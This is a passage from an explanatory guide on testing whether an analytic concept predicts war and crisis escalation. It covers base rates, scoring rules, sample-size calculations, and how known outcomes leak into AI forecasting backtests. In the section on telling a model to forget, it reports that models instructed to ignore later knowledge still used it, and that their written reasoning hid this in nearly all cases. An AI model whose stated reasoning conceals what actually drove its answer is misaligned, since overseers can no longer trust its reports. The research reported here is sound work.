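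Ward, Metternich and colleagues, in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, found the same pattern when they tested a famous model of civil war, by James Fearon and David Laitin, on new data. They fixed the model on data up to 1999 and used it to forecast the 33 civil wars that broke out from 2000 to 2009. The results depended on how high a probability had to be before it counted as a warning:

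| Warn if the probability is above | Outbreaks caught, of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 |
| 5% | 21 | 508 |

With the 10% threshold, about one warning in 18 was right. Accuracy was 79%, while forecasting peace everywhere would have achieved about 97.5%.

The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better and zero is perfect. When events are rare, nearly any cautious forecast gets a low score, so a score is informative only when compared with a rival's. The model scored 0.029, while a forecaster who gave every country a 0% chance of civil war every year would have scored 0.025.

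The test by Ward and colleagues inflated the model's forecasts by letting each country's probability build up over every year without a civil war. Nigeria's rose from 15% in 2000 to 54% in 2004, although its modelled chance of civil war in any single year stayed at roughly 15%. The 54% was the probability that a war would have started by 2004, so it was too high as a forecast for 2004 alone. This explains at least part of the gap between the 81 civil wars forecast and the 33 that occurred.

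### The forecast to beat

A concept should at least beat the base rate. A harder rival is *persistence*, the forecast that places with recent fighting will see more of it. Suppose that 40 of 100 crises are between states that fought each other in the previous ten years, and that 14 of those escalate, compared with 6 of the other 60. If a concept flags 20 crises at random from the 40 and five at random from the 60, then on average 30% of the flagged crises will escalate, compared with 17% of the rest. The flagged crises escalate nearly twice as often only because more of them are between states that fought recently, which anyone could look up.

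The tester can expose this by comparing flagged and unflagged crises within each group, where the difference disappears. Another way is to compare Brier scores. With the same overall rate of 20%, the expected scores are:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 20% for every crisis | 0.160 |
| Persistence: 35% after a recent war, 10% otherwise | 0.145 |
| Hollow backing as claimed: 50% if flagged, 10% otherwise | 0.130 |

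Persistence alone provides half of the improvement over the base rate that hollow backing is expected to provide. The two forecasts may also overlap, since allies might tire of backing a state that keeps going to war. The fairest test therefore compares persistence alone with persistence plus the hollow-backing flag.

Mueller and Rauh built this order into their forecasting model. They used 3.8 million newspaper articles to predict armed conflict with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The trees mostly split countries by conflict history first, then used news topics to refine the forecast within those groups. The news helped most with what they call hard cases, outbreaks in countries without recent conflict. A concept would also be especially valuable there, because a forecast that assumes past conditions will continue gives no warning of a new outbreak.

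A third rival is a simple *structural model*, which uses slow-moving conditions such as a country's income and population. In *The perils of policy by p-value* (2010), Ward, Greenhill and Bakke compared the statistical significance of each variable with its predictive power in two of the most influential models of civil war, one by Fearon and Laitin and the other by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler. They found that significance was a poor guide to which variables improved prediction. According to the paper's prize citation, published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, models with little more than income per person and population predicted new civil wars better than elaborate models with additional significant variables.

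A large dataset can make a small effect statistically significant. Suppose a dataset has 6,000 country-years, half with some condition and half without, and civil war breaks out in 2.5% of the years with the condition and 1.5% of the years without it. The p-value for the difference is about 0.006, which most journals would consider strong evidence. But a warning based on the condition would be wrong 97.5% of the time. If one country-year with an outbreak and one without were picked at random, ranking them by the condition would place the outbreak higher only 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

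That last measure is the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, calculated it for both civil-war models by dividing the data into four parts, fitting each model on three and testing it on the fourth. Collier and Hoeffler's model scored 0.81 and Fearon and Laitin's 0.74. A model can reach these respectable scores and still produce the long list of false alarms above, because AUC ignores how rare the event is. The scores are also probably too high, because Kindel split the rows at random, so a model could be fitted on a country in one year and tested on the same country a year or two later. Fearon and Laitin's model scored 0.65 on the years 2000 to 2009, although the accumulating probabilities may have lowered that score.

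A structural rival to hollow backing might use whether the states share a border, how their forces compare and whether they fought recently. The tester should fit it on the same past crises available to the concept's author and freeze it before scoring begins. If an AI forecaster or a prediction market covers the crises being scored, its forecast is also a rival. The tester should check old models on recent data before using them as rivals, since a leading model of political instability lost much of its accuracy over time.

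### Whether the base rate has moved

A historical base rate is useful only if wars still occur at that rate. In Clauset's analysis, large wars occurred on average once every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. The earlier rate gives an 80% chance of at least one large war in the next decade, and the later rate gives 54%. Researchers disagree about whether the "long peace" since 1945 reflects a lower risk of war or good luck.

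Clauset used a *stationary* model, in which the rules that generate wars never change, to test whether the relative peace from 1940 to 2003 could be luck. The model kept the years in which 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. In the simulations, 62% of histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. Long lulls are common because war sizes are extremely uneven, with many small wars and a few enormous ones.

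That figure is the chance of finding such a lull anywhere in the record. The lull would be more surprising to someone who had a reason to pick 1940 in advance. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 would be about one in ten. But few people would have picked 1940 without knowing what came next, and starting the count just after the Second World War broke out makes the later period look as peaceful as possible.

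Clauset then extended the simulations into the future and found that the long peace would have to last about another century before it stood out clearly from chance. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In an interview, *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset said that a model that included who fought, where and why might need less time.

The counts are too small to support Clauset's further conclusion that any change cannot have been dramatic. The 95% interval for the change in rate, from 19 large wars in 117 years to five in 64, runs from a fall of 86% to a rise of 33%. The data are compatible with no change, but also with large wars becoming several times less frequent.

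Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, also concluded that their data, 565 conflicts over two thousand years, were evidence neither for nor against a change. Conflicts that killed at least five million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. At that rate, the chance of going 60 years without one is about 52%. When they scaled each death toll up to today's world population, more old conflicts passed the threshold and the average gap fell to 35 years. The chance of 60 years without one is then about 18%, which is lower but still not remarkable.

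Other researchers do find a change. A *change-point analysis* searches for dates when the pattern in the data shifted, and penalizes each additional date so that it doesn't find too many. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (2019), Fagan, Knight and colleagues first tested the available methods on simulated data with sizes as uneven as those of wars. Most failed to find the right number of changes. They then combined two that did better, and in the historical data they found changes around 1910 and 1950, with possible ones in the 1830s and around 1994. These dates suggest that the first half of the 20th century was unusually violent, so the period after 1950 may be partly a return to normal.

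The date of the change is uncertain. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, put it most likely at 1950, but an earlier analysis by two of them had pointed to 1965, according to PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*. The evidence for a decline also depends on the measure. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no convincing decline in the raw sizes of wars, but a probability of at least 66% that wars after 1947 killed a smaller share of the world's population. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Dividing by population makes sense for measuring how dangerous war is to an average person, but it does not help forecast whether a crisis will escalate.

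The strongest evidence of a decline concerns the number of wars. *After the Hemoclysm*, by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, uses Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. There were 1.34 wars a year up to 1950. At that rate there would have been about 82 in the next 61 years, but there were 49. If the rate had not changed, the probability of 49 or fewer would be below 0.0001. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate, which this calculation treats as known exactly, raises the probability, but it stays below 0.001. If wars cluster together, the result is weaker still.

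Much of the disagreement comes from which list of wars is used. Clauset used the Correlates of War list, which has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913 because of its rule on British and French recognition. On that list, wars were half as frequent in the 19th century as after 1950, while in Project Mars they were nearly twice as frequent. Project Mars covers the 19th century better, but it also includes civil wars fought between conventional armies, so it is a less direct guide to wars between states.

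The evidence for a decline weakens as wars get larger. For wars with more than 4,178 soldiers killed, the median in Project Mars, the p-value was about 0.03. Spagat and colleagues calculated that around this size, a test would have less than an even chance of detecting a 30% fall in the rate. For much larger wars, they found no clear sign of a change, but their test would probably have missed one. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that conventional wars of all sizes, taken together, became less frequent after 1950, but the rate of very large wars could be close to either of Clauset's figures.

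The rate may be changing again. Uppsala University recorded two conflicts between states in 2023 and eight in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. A year with eight or more would happen about once in 900 years if such conflicts were independent and still averaged two a year. But they were not independent. PRIO links several of them to a single regional conflict involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

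A shift in the base rate can make a worthless concept look good. "Crises in which both sides have nuclear weapons" includes only crises after 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb. If war became less frequent around 1950 for some other reason, these crises will look safer than the average crisis since 1816, even if nuclear weapons made no difference. The tester should compare them with non-nuclear crises from the same decades, and take the base rate and the rival forecast from those decades too.

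## Work out how many cases the test needs

Once the base rate and the rival forecast are settled, the tester can calculate how many cases the test needs. The tester has to do this before scoring, because each held-out case can be used only once. A tester who scores 20 crises, finds no sign that the concept predicts them and then discovers that the test needed 50 has used up 20 cases and learned little from them.

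The number of cases needed depends on what the concept is supposed to do. Most of the figures below are for a test with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level. A concept with the stated effect would pass about four times in five, and a worthless one would pass at most about one time in twenty. The test is one-sided because the claim, made in advance, is that flagged cases are *more* likely to escalate.

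| What the concept should do | Size of the effect | Independent cases | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give right answers on balanced cases | Right 90% of the time | 8 | 4 |
| | Right 70% of the time | 37 | about 18 |
| | Right 60% of the time | 158 | 79 |
| Flag cases where a rare event is likelier | 50% if flagged, 10% if not | 52 | about 10 |
| | 20% if flagged, 7.5% if not | about 400 | about 40 |
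| Rank cases by risk | AUC of 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5) | about 100 | about 10 |
| | AUC of 0.65 | about 260 | about 26 |
| Give accurate probabilities | Number of events known to within about 20% of the forecast | about 460 | about 93 |
| Improve on a rival forecast | Brier score lower by 0.02 | about 350 | about 70 |

The row on accurate probabilities uses a 95% margin of error instead of power. That row and the last one assume a base rate of 20%. All the figures are for independent cases. If the crises come from a few rivalries and the design effect is 2.2, as in the earlier example, the test needs about 114 crises instead of 52. It also needs more cases if the concept was chosen as the best of several. A tester who will use Bayes' rule can plan for a target change in the odds instead.

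### Yes-or-no answers on balanced cases

The simplest claim is that analysts who use the concept are right more often than a coin toss when two answers are equally likely to be correct. A tester can create such cases by pairing each crisis that escalated with a similar one that did not, then asking the analysts which of the two escalated. The *exact binomial test* gives the probability that guessing would get at least as many pairs right as the analysts did.

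If the analysts are right 90% of the time, eight pairs are enough. Guessing would get seven or more right 3.5% of the time, and the analysts would do so 81% of the time. Nine or ten pairs are slightly worse. Eight right out of ten has a p-value of 5.5%, so the analysts can still make only one mistake, and they have more chances to make a second. With 11 pairs they can make two mistakes, and power rises to 91%.

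Testing a weaker concept takes many more pairs. If analysts are right 80% of the time, the test needs 18 pairs. At 70% it needs 37, and they must get 24 right to pass. At 60% it needs 158, and they must get 90 right. Halving the analysts' advantage over guessing roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed.

This test is useless for rare events unless the tester pairs them. Suppose hollow backing works as claimed. Analysts who answer "escalation" for every flagged crisis and "no escalation" for the others will be right 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 90% = 80% of the time, the same as if they always answered "no escalation". Adding more cases would not show an improvement in accuracy, even though the concept is very informative.

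### Flags and rare events

For rare events, it is better to compare the flagged cases with the others. *Fisher's exact test* holds the numbers of flags and events fixed and calculates how often flags placed at random would coincide with at least as many events as the actual flags did.

Suppose 50 cases include five wars, and analysts flag 10 of the 50. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose which five cases are the wars, and in 102,252 of them at least three wars are among the flagged cases. Catching three wars therefore gives a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. Catching four gives 0.004, and catching all five gives 0.00012.

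So five wars can provide strong evidence, but only a strong concept is likely to produce it. With 10 flags and five wars, the chance of passing is:

| Chance of war if flagged | Chance of war if not | Chance that the concept passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 32% |
| 30% | 5% | 72% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 96% |

The concept in the first row would be useful, since the cases it flags are nearly three times as likely to end in war. But this test would fail to detect it about two times in three. Detecting it with 80% power would require about 400 cases, including about 40 wars.

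Zhong, Hartman and Zhang (2026), in *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes*, give formulas for planning medical tests of this kind. For a difference between two probabilities, the number of cases is:

N = (zα + zβ)² × [p₁(1 − p₁)/f + p₀(1 − p₀)/(1 − f)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ and p₀ are the chances of the event with and without the flag, and f is the share of cases flagged. zα is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% significance level, and zβ is 0.842 for 80% power. If p₁ is 50%, p₀ is 10% and a quarter of crises are flagged, the formula gives 44 crises.

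That is slightly too few, because the formula uses an approximation that works badly when events are scarce. As a safeguard, Zhong and colleagues recommend planning for at least 10 events by default, which at a 20% base rate means 50 crises. Counting every possible result of Fisher's test gives a similar answer. Power is 79% with 48 crises, 12 of them flagged, and 82% with 52 crises, 13 of them flagged. At about five international crises a year, 52 new ones would take more than ten years.

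Poor teaching makes the wait much longer. In the earlier example, when analysts only half understood hollow backing, 30% of the crises they flagged escalated, compared with 14% of the rest. Detecting that difference takes about 210 crises, or more than 40 years. The tester can avoid most of this delay by first using fictional crises to check that the analysts understand the concept.

Often the tester can't add cases because only so many have occurred, and has to calculate the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest effect the test would detect with 80% power. With 50 cases, five wars and 10 flagged cases, that effect is a chance of war of about 32% in flagged cases and 4.4% in the others, a ratio of about seven. If nobody believes that the concept is that strong, a failed test will reveal little about the concept, and the tester should save the cases for a larger test.

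### Why small tests exaggerate

A concept with a modest effect can pass a small test by luck, and its effect will then look much too large. For example, the concept that gives flagged cases a 20% chance of war and the others 7.5% has a true ratio of 2.7. It passes the test on 50 cases only if at least three of the 10 flagged cases end in war, which leaves at most two wars among the other 40. The observed rates are then at least 30% and at most 5%, a ratio of six or more, which is more than twice the true ratio.

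The same thing happens with yes-or-no answers. On 20 balanced cases, analysts have to get at least 15 right to pass. If their true accuracy is 60%, they will pass only about 13% of the time, and when they do, their measured accuracy will be at least 75%.

Some models in medical journals have been tested on extremely few events. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) describes a test of a model for predicting death after chest surgery. Eight of the 155 patients died, and the reported c-index was 0.95. The c-index is a version of the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks events above non-events. Another test had a single event and reported a c-index of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. With one event, a model gets a perfect score if it ranks that patient above everyone else.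 The interval has no width because the usual formula for the standard error gives zero when the score is perfect, however few events there are.

The results of small tests aren't inflated on average, though. Collins and colleagues tested six published models on random samples from the records of more than two million British patients, drawing 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from five to 1,000 events. Individual results varied widely when events were few, but by 50 events the average c-index was within 0.1% of the true value. The inflation comes from looking only at the tests that pass. A tester whose concept has passed a small test should therefore expect a weaker effect next time, and plan the next test with enough cases to detect it.

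### Ranking cases by risk

Some concepts imply a ranking instead of a flag. For example, analysts might score each crisis from 0 to 10 for how far the allies' promises have outrun their planning. The AUC suits such a claim, and a well-known formula by Hanley and McNeil gives its standard error:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

Here A is the AUC, n₁ is the number of events, n₀ is the number of non-events, Q₁ is A/(2 − A) and Q₂ is 2A²/(1 + A). With an AUC of 0.75, 10 events and 90 non-events, the standard error is 0.092, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.93. Adding 10 events to these 100 cases would reduce the standard error to 0.067, while adding 810 non-events instead would reduce it only to 0.090.

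Huang, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?*, proved a general version of this result. When events are a small enough share of the data, the precision of many standard tests depends on the number of events and hardly at all on the total number of cases. In their simplest illustration, a measurement is a fifth of a standard deviation higher in events than in non-events. When they fixed the number of events at 100 and raised the total number of cases from 200 to 2,000, the test's power levelled off well below 100%.

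The usual formula for comparing two averages gives a power of 29% with 200 cases and 50% with 2,000, at a two-sided 5% level. Adding more non-events could never raise it above 52%. If half of the 2,000 cases had been events, power would have been over 99%. Huang and colleagues also showed that a small subset of the non-events gives nearly the same power as all of them, which supports the practice of keeping every war but only a sample of the peaceful cases.

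Adding peaceful cases can even make a result look slightly weaker. In the earlier test, analysts flagged 20% of 50 cases and caught three of the five wars, which gave a p-value of 0.048. If they had flagged 20% of 500 cases and still caught three of the five wars, the p-value would have been 0.057.

If there are nine non-events for each event, about 10 events are enough to distinguish an AUC of 0.75 from guessing. An AUC of 0.65 requires about 26 events, and an AUC of 0.56, like that of the statistically significant but nearly useless civil-war predictor described earlier, requires about 160. Ranking all the cases together requires fewer events than comparing them in pairs. With an AUC of 0.75, analysts shown random pairs of one war and one non-war would pick the war about 75% of the time, and a paired test would need 23 wars to distinguish that from guessing, instead of about 10.

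Showing that a concept improves on an existing model takes many more events than showing that it predicts better than chance. Suppose a structural model has an AUC of 0.75, and adding the concept raises it to 0.80. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, showing that the second AUC is higher would take about 200 events. That is more than twice the number of wars between states since 1816.

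### Accurate probabilities

A concept can rank crises well and still give the wrong probabilities. For example, it might give flagged crises a 50% chance of escalating when the true figure is 30%. Researchers who test medical prediction models have studied how much data it takes to detect this kind of error.

Collins and colleagues concluded that such a test needs at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more. Just under half of the published tests covered by an earlier review had used fewer than 100. Even 200 may not be enough, because Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found that the number also depends on how widely a model's predictions are spread. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, they calculated that a test would need 2,430 patients, 531 of them with a clot.

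Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, worked through an example with a rarer event, the failure of a mechanical heart valve. They expected it in 1.8% of patients, and calculated that the test needed 9,835 people to include 177 failures. It needed that many to estimate the *calibration slope*, which shows whether predictions are too extreme. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the high predictions tend to be too high and the low ones too low. The test would need 116 failures to estimate whether the benefits of acting on predictions above 8% would outweigh the harm from false alarms.

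Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* how misleading a small test can be. They took a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed its probabilities were exactly right, and simulated 100 tests of it, each with 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated. For patients with a predicted risk under 5%, the estimate of their actual risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the tests. For those with a predicted risk of 90%, it ranged from about 60% to 100%. Many of these tests would have led researchers to reject or adjust a model that was already correct.

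Even the total number of events is hard to check. If forecasts imply a certain number of wars, the natural measure is the number observed divided by the number expected, O/E. Riley and colleagues give an approximate standard error for its logarithm:

SE(ln(O/E)) ≈ √((1 − φ)/O)

Here φ is the base rate and O is the number of events. Suppose the base rate is 20%, the forecasts imply 10 escalations, and 10 occur. The standard error is 0.28, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.57 to 1.74. The forecasts could still be far too high or far too low and have matched the total by coincidence. Narrowing the interval to about 20% either way takes 93 events, close to the clinical minimum of 100.

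These rules apply only in part, because they are for models that give many different probabilities. Hollow backing gives only two, so a tester doesn't need to estimate a whole calibration curve. A tester who only wants to know whether flagged crises escalate more often can also ignore the rules, and needs about 10 events if the effect is strong. But using the probabilities themselves still requires many cases. If the chance of escalation in flagged crises is near 50%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points either way takes 96 flagged crises. If analysts flag a quarter of crises, that means 384 crises in all, or more than 75 years' worth. Even the full Correlates of War Project list of wars between states, with 95 wars, falls short of the clinical minimum.

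### Forecasts with and without the concept

Another way to test a concept is to teach it to one group of forecasters and not to another, then give both groups the same questions. For each question, the tester subtracts the Brier score of the forecast made with the concept from the score of the forecast made without it. A positive difference is a gain. The number of questions needed is:

n = ((zα + zβ)s / δ)²

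Here δ is the average gain and s is the standard deviation of the gains from question to question. With δ at 0.02 and s at 0.15, the formula gives 348 questions. If δ is only 0.01, the number rises to about 1,390. Recruiting more forecasters can average out their individual errors but not the luck in how each crisis ended, so it can't replace adding more questions.

Luck matters so much because small forecasting errors affect scores less than chance does. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) splits a forecaster's score into parts, including one that depends on luck and one that depends on skill. Suppose an event has a true chance of 20% and a forecaster says 30%. The error worsens the forecaster's Brier score by an average of 0.1², or 0.01, per question. But the 30% forecast scores better than a 20% forecast if the event happens and worse if it does not, and the standard deviation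 of that difference is 0.08. Showing that a forecaster who says 20% is better would take about 400 such questions. If the error were only five percentage points, it would take about 1,600, because the average penalty falls by three-quarters while the standard deviation only halves.

Comparing scores is also a stricter test than Fisher's. If hollow backing works as claimed, it improves on the base-rate forecast by 0.03, and the standard deviation of the gain is about 0.16. The formula then gives about 180 crises, while Fisher's test needs 52. The comparison needs more because a concept shows a gain only if it is informative enough to make up for any overconfidence in its probabilities. If flagged crises were no more likely to escalate than others, forecasting 50% for some and 10% for the rest would make the score worse by 0.03. The tester should use Fisher's test to check whether the flag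 carries any information, and compare scores to check whether forecasters should adopt its probabilities.

*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, illustrates how many questions it can take to identify the better forecaster. It compared a forecaster who knew the true probability of every event with others whose forecasts contained random errors. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the result was statistically significant less than half of the time. A forecaster who was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points still beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. The forecaster with the largest errors, whose noise was twice as large, won about 8% of them. These conditions made it easier to tell forecasters apart, since the questions were independent and about half of the events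 happened.

Metaculus also runs real tournaments, called FutureEval, between AI forecasting bots and professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of 10 professionals beat a team of the 10 best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. A team's score on a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the other team's. A lead of 0.26 points is equivalent to giving the right answer a 50.13% chance when the other team gives it 50%.

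If that were the true gap, detecting it with 80% power would take about 900 times as many questions as the tournament had. Nobody needs to detect a gap that small, but the tournament couldn't rule out a larger one. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals could be anywhere from about six points better than the bots to about six points worse.

The spring tournament was more precise. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that the professionals led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 ahead. That implies a minimum detectable effect of about 4.5 points, roughly the gain from giving the right answer a probability of 52.3% instead of 50%. The lead shrank between spring and summer, but the change had a p-value of 0.784, so it is not evidence that the bots caught up further. Tournaments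 of this size can detect large gaps, such as the professionals' highly significant 20-point lead in the second quarter of 2025.

A test can fail to find a difference simply because it has too few cases. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI models with superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The one-sided p-values for the leading models were between 0.14 and 0.41, so the test could not reject equal accuracy, which is not enough to show parity. To show parity, a tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then collect enough questions for the whole confidence interval to fall inside that margin. Showing that a concept is worthless requires the same steps.

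### When the usual formulas fail

Most statistical software calculates a p-value by dividing an estimated effect by its standard error and comparing the result with a bell curve. This *Wald test* can fail badly when there are few events. Suppose all five wars in the 50-case test are among the 10 flagged cases, which is the best result the concept could have achieved. An ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate for the effect of the flag, because a larger effect always fits the data better. The software may stop at a huge estimate with an even larger standard error and report a p-value near 1, while Fisher's test gives 0.00012.

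*Firth's method* solves this by adding a penalty that pulls extreme estimates back towards zero. Zhong and colleagues recommend committing to it in advance when a test will have only about five to 10 events for each effect it estimates. With a single yes-or-no flag, the method is equivalent to adding half a case to each cell of the table:

| | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 + 0.5 | 5 + 0.5 |
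| Not flagged | 0 + 0.5 | 40 + 0.5 |

The odds ratio, which was infinite, becomes (5.5 × 40.5) / (5.5 × 0.5) = 81. A rough 95% interval runs from about 4 to 1,700, so the flag is clearly informative, but the interval is too wide to show how strong it is. For a single flag, Fisher's test is enough to decide whether the concept passes. Firth's method is most useful when the tester also wants to estimate the effect or include the rival forecast in the same regression.

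A *permutation test* can give a p-value for almost any score, including those with no convenient formula for one. The tester calculates the concept's score, shuffles the flags among the cases at random, and calculates the score again. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of scores, counting the real one, that are at least as good as the real one. Fisher's test does the same for a simple table but counts every possible shuffle.

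To find out whether hollow backing predicts better than persistence alone, the tester can shuffle flags only among crises with the same persistence forecast. A concept that only picks out states that fought recently will then do no better than its shuffled versions.

When crises in the same rivalry tend to end the same way, and analysts using the concept flag either all of a rivalry's crises or none, the tester has to shuffle the flags among whole rivalries rather than single crises. That can leave few possible shuffles even when there are many crises. Suppose 40 crises come from eight rivalries, and the analysts flagged every crisis in two of them. There are only 28 ways to choose two rivalries from eight, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/28, or 0.036. At the 0.05 level, the concept can pass only if the two flagged rivalries fit the outcomes better than any other pair would. If the analysts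 flagged just one rivalry, the lowest possible p-value is 1/8, and the concept cannot pass.

Simulation is often the easiest way to find the power of a complicated design. Snell and colleagues recommend it for choosing the size of medical tests, and the steps are much the same here. The tester writes a program that makes up crises in rivalries, flags some of them with a realistic error rate, and randomly picks which ones escalate, using the probabilities in the claim. The program then runs the planned test on these crises and records whether the concept passed. If the concept passes in 800 of 1,000 runs, the test has about 80% power. The tester should also run the program with the flag having no effect, to check that a worthless concept passes no more than about 50 times in 1,000.

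## Guard the test against leaked outcomes and lucky picks

The calculations so far assume that a worthless concept passes a test at most about one time in twenty. It can pass far more often if the people who devised or applied it knew how the cases ended, or if somebody tried many concepts and kept the one that happened to fit.

Even slight leakage can produce a convincing result. Suppose a fifth of crises escalate and hollow backing does not predict which ones. The AI's training data has leaked the outcomes of one crisis in five, and among those it flags exactly the ones that escalated. It flags a quarter of the other crises at random. Overall, it will flag 40% of the crises that escalated and 20% of the rest. Flagged crises will escalate 33% of the time and unflagged ones 16%, so hollow backing will seem to double the risk.

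### How outcomes reach the test

An AI trained on written history has read how past wars ended, and so have most analysts. Researchers often try to get around this with a *backtest*, in which a model forecasts past events as if from an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways backtests can leak outcomes to the model.

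The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a 2025 backtest includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would not have turned 100 until 2026, so a forecaster can infer that the answer is no from the fact that the tester already knows it. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set leaked their answers this way, and at least 10% did in another. The hollow-backing test could have the same problem. A crisis counts as escalated as soon as war begins, but it counts as quiet only after 12 months. If the tester stopped in July 2027 and scored every crisis whose outcome was known by then, all of them would have escalated. The tester should score only crises whose full 12 months have passed.

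Search engines also leak outcomes. Publishers update web pages without changing the date, so a search limited to old pages can return new information. Even when the dates are right, the engine ranks old pages using what people care about now. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

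A model's training data may also include events after its *training cutoff*, the date when that data supposedly ends. Developers publish these dates as a guide but don't guarantee them. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, reported no known meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it produced the date of their meeting that month, though this may have been a guess based on earlier reports. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or counting only events after the model's release.

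Finally, a model may copy human forecasts. Many test questions come from prediction markets, and a model that finds the market's price can match human accuracy by repeating it.

Some predictors already contain information about the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. A test of hollow backing would have the same problem if analysts read a memoir, written after the war, in which a betrayed minister recalls that the allies never meant to help. The analysts' files should contain only documents that existed by the date of the judgment.

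### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy would be to tell the AI to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models, using 477 questions from forecasting tournaments. Some questions had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff, and the rest had resolved after every cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models would do equally well on both sets.

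Telling the models to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed only 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets. The instruction worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed a third of the gap, compared with 91% for business questions. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember heavily reported events best, which would make wars among the worst subjects for a backtest.

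Two checks make it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, with Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models' average worsened from 0.11 to 0.24. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before one model's cutoff and after the other's. The model that could have seen the answers scored 0.136 and the other 0.204, although they did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

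Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably expose the leak. Models trained specifically to reason wrote explanations that didn't mention forbidden facts in 98.8% of cases, yet they had larger gaps than the other models. A tester therefore has to look for leakage in the scores, by comparing cases the model could have read about with cases it could not.

### Following a war as it happened

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, kept models from recalling outcomes by testing five of them on the Middle East conflict that broke out in late February 2026, after their training had ended. They picked 11 moments from the first days, including the Israeli and American strikes on Iran and Qatar's halt to energy production. At each moment the models received only news articles dated earlier, from a pool that grew from 158 to 1,787 articles. The models answered 42 questions in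 all, estimating the probability of further developments such as Iranian retaliation or British involvement.

The score was one minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% would score 0.5. The models averaged 0.72. They did best on economic effects, at 0.79, and worse on political signals and whether the war would spread, both at 0.67. This is some evidence that models can forecast parts of a war they have never read about. But overconfident forecasts can score higher than honest ones. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. The researchers acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they rely more on their reading of the models' arguments.

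Using a new war did not remove every leak. The researchers chose the moments and questions after the first days of fighting, and people who know that traffic through the Strait of Hormuz nearly stopped are more likely to ask whether Iran would disrupt it. The articles may also have included later news. One model's answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's timeline places on 3 March. This could have happened if a publisher updated an article after its listed date.

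The 42 questions are also all about one conflict. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example of rivalries, they carry about as much information as three independent cases.

### What clean cases cost

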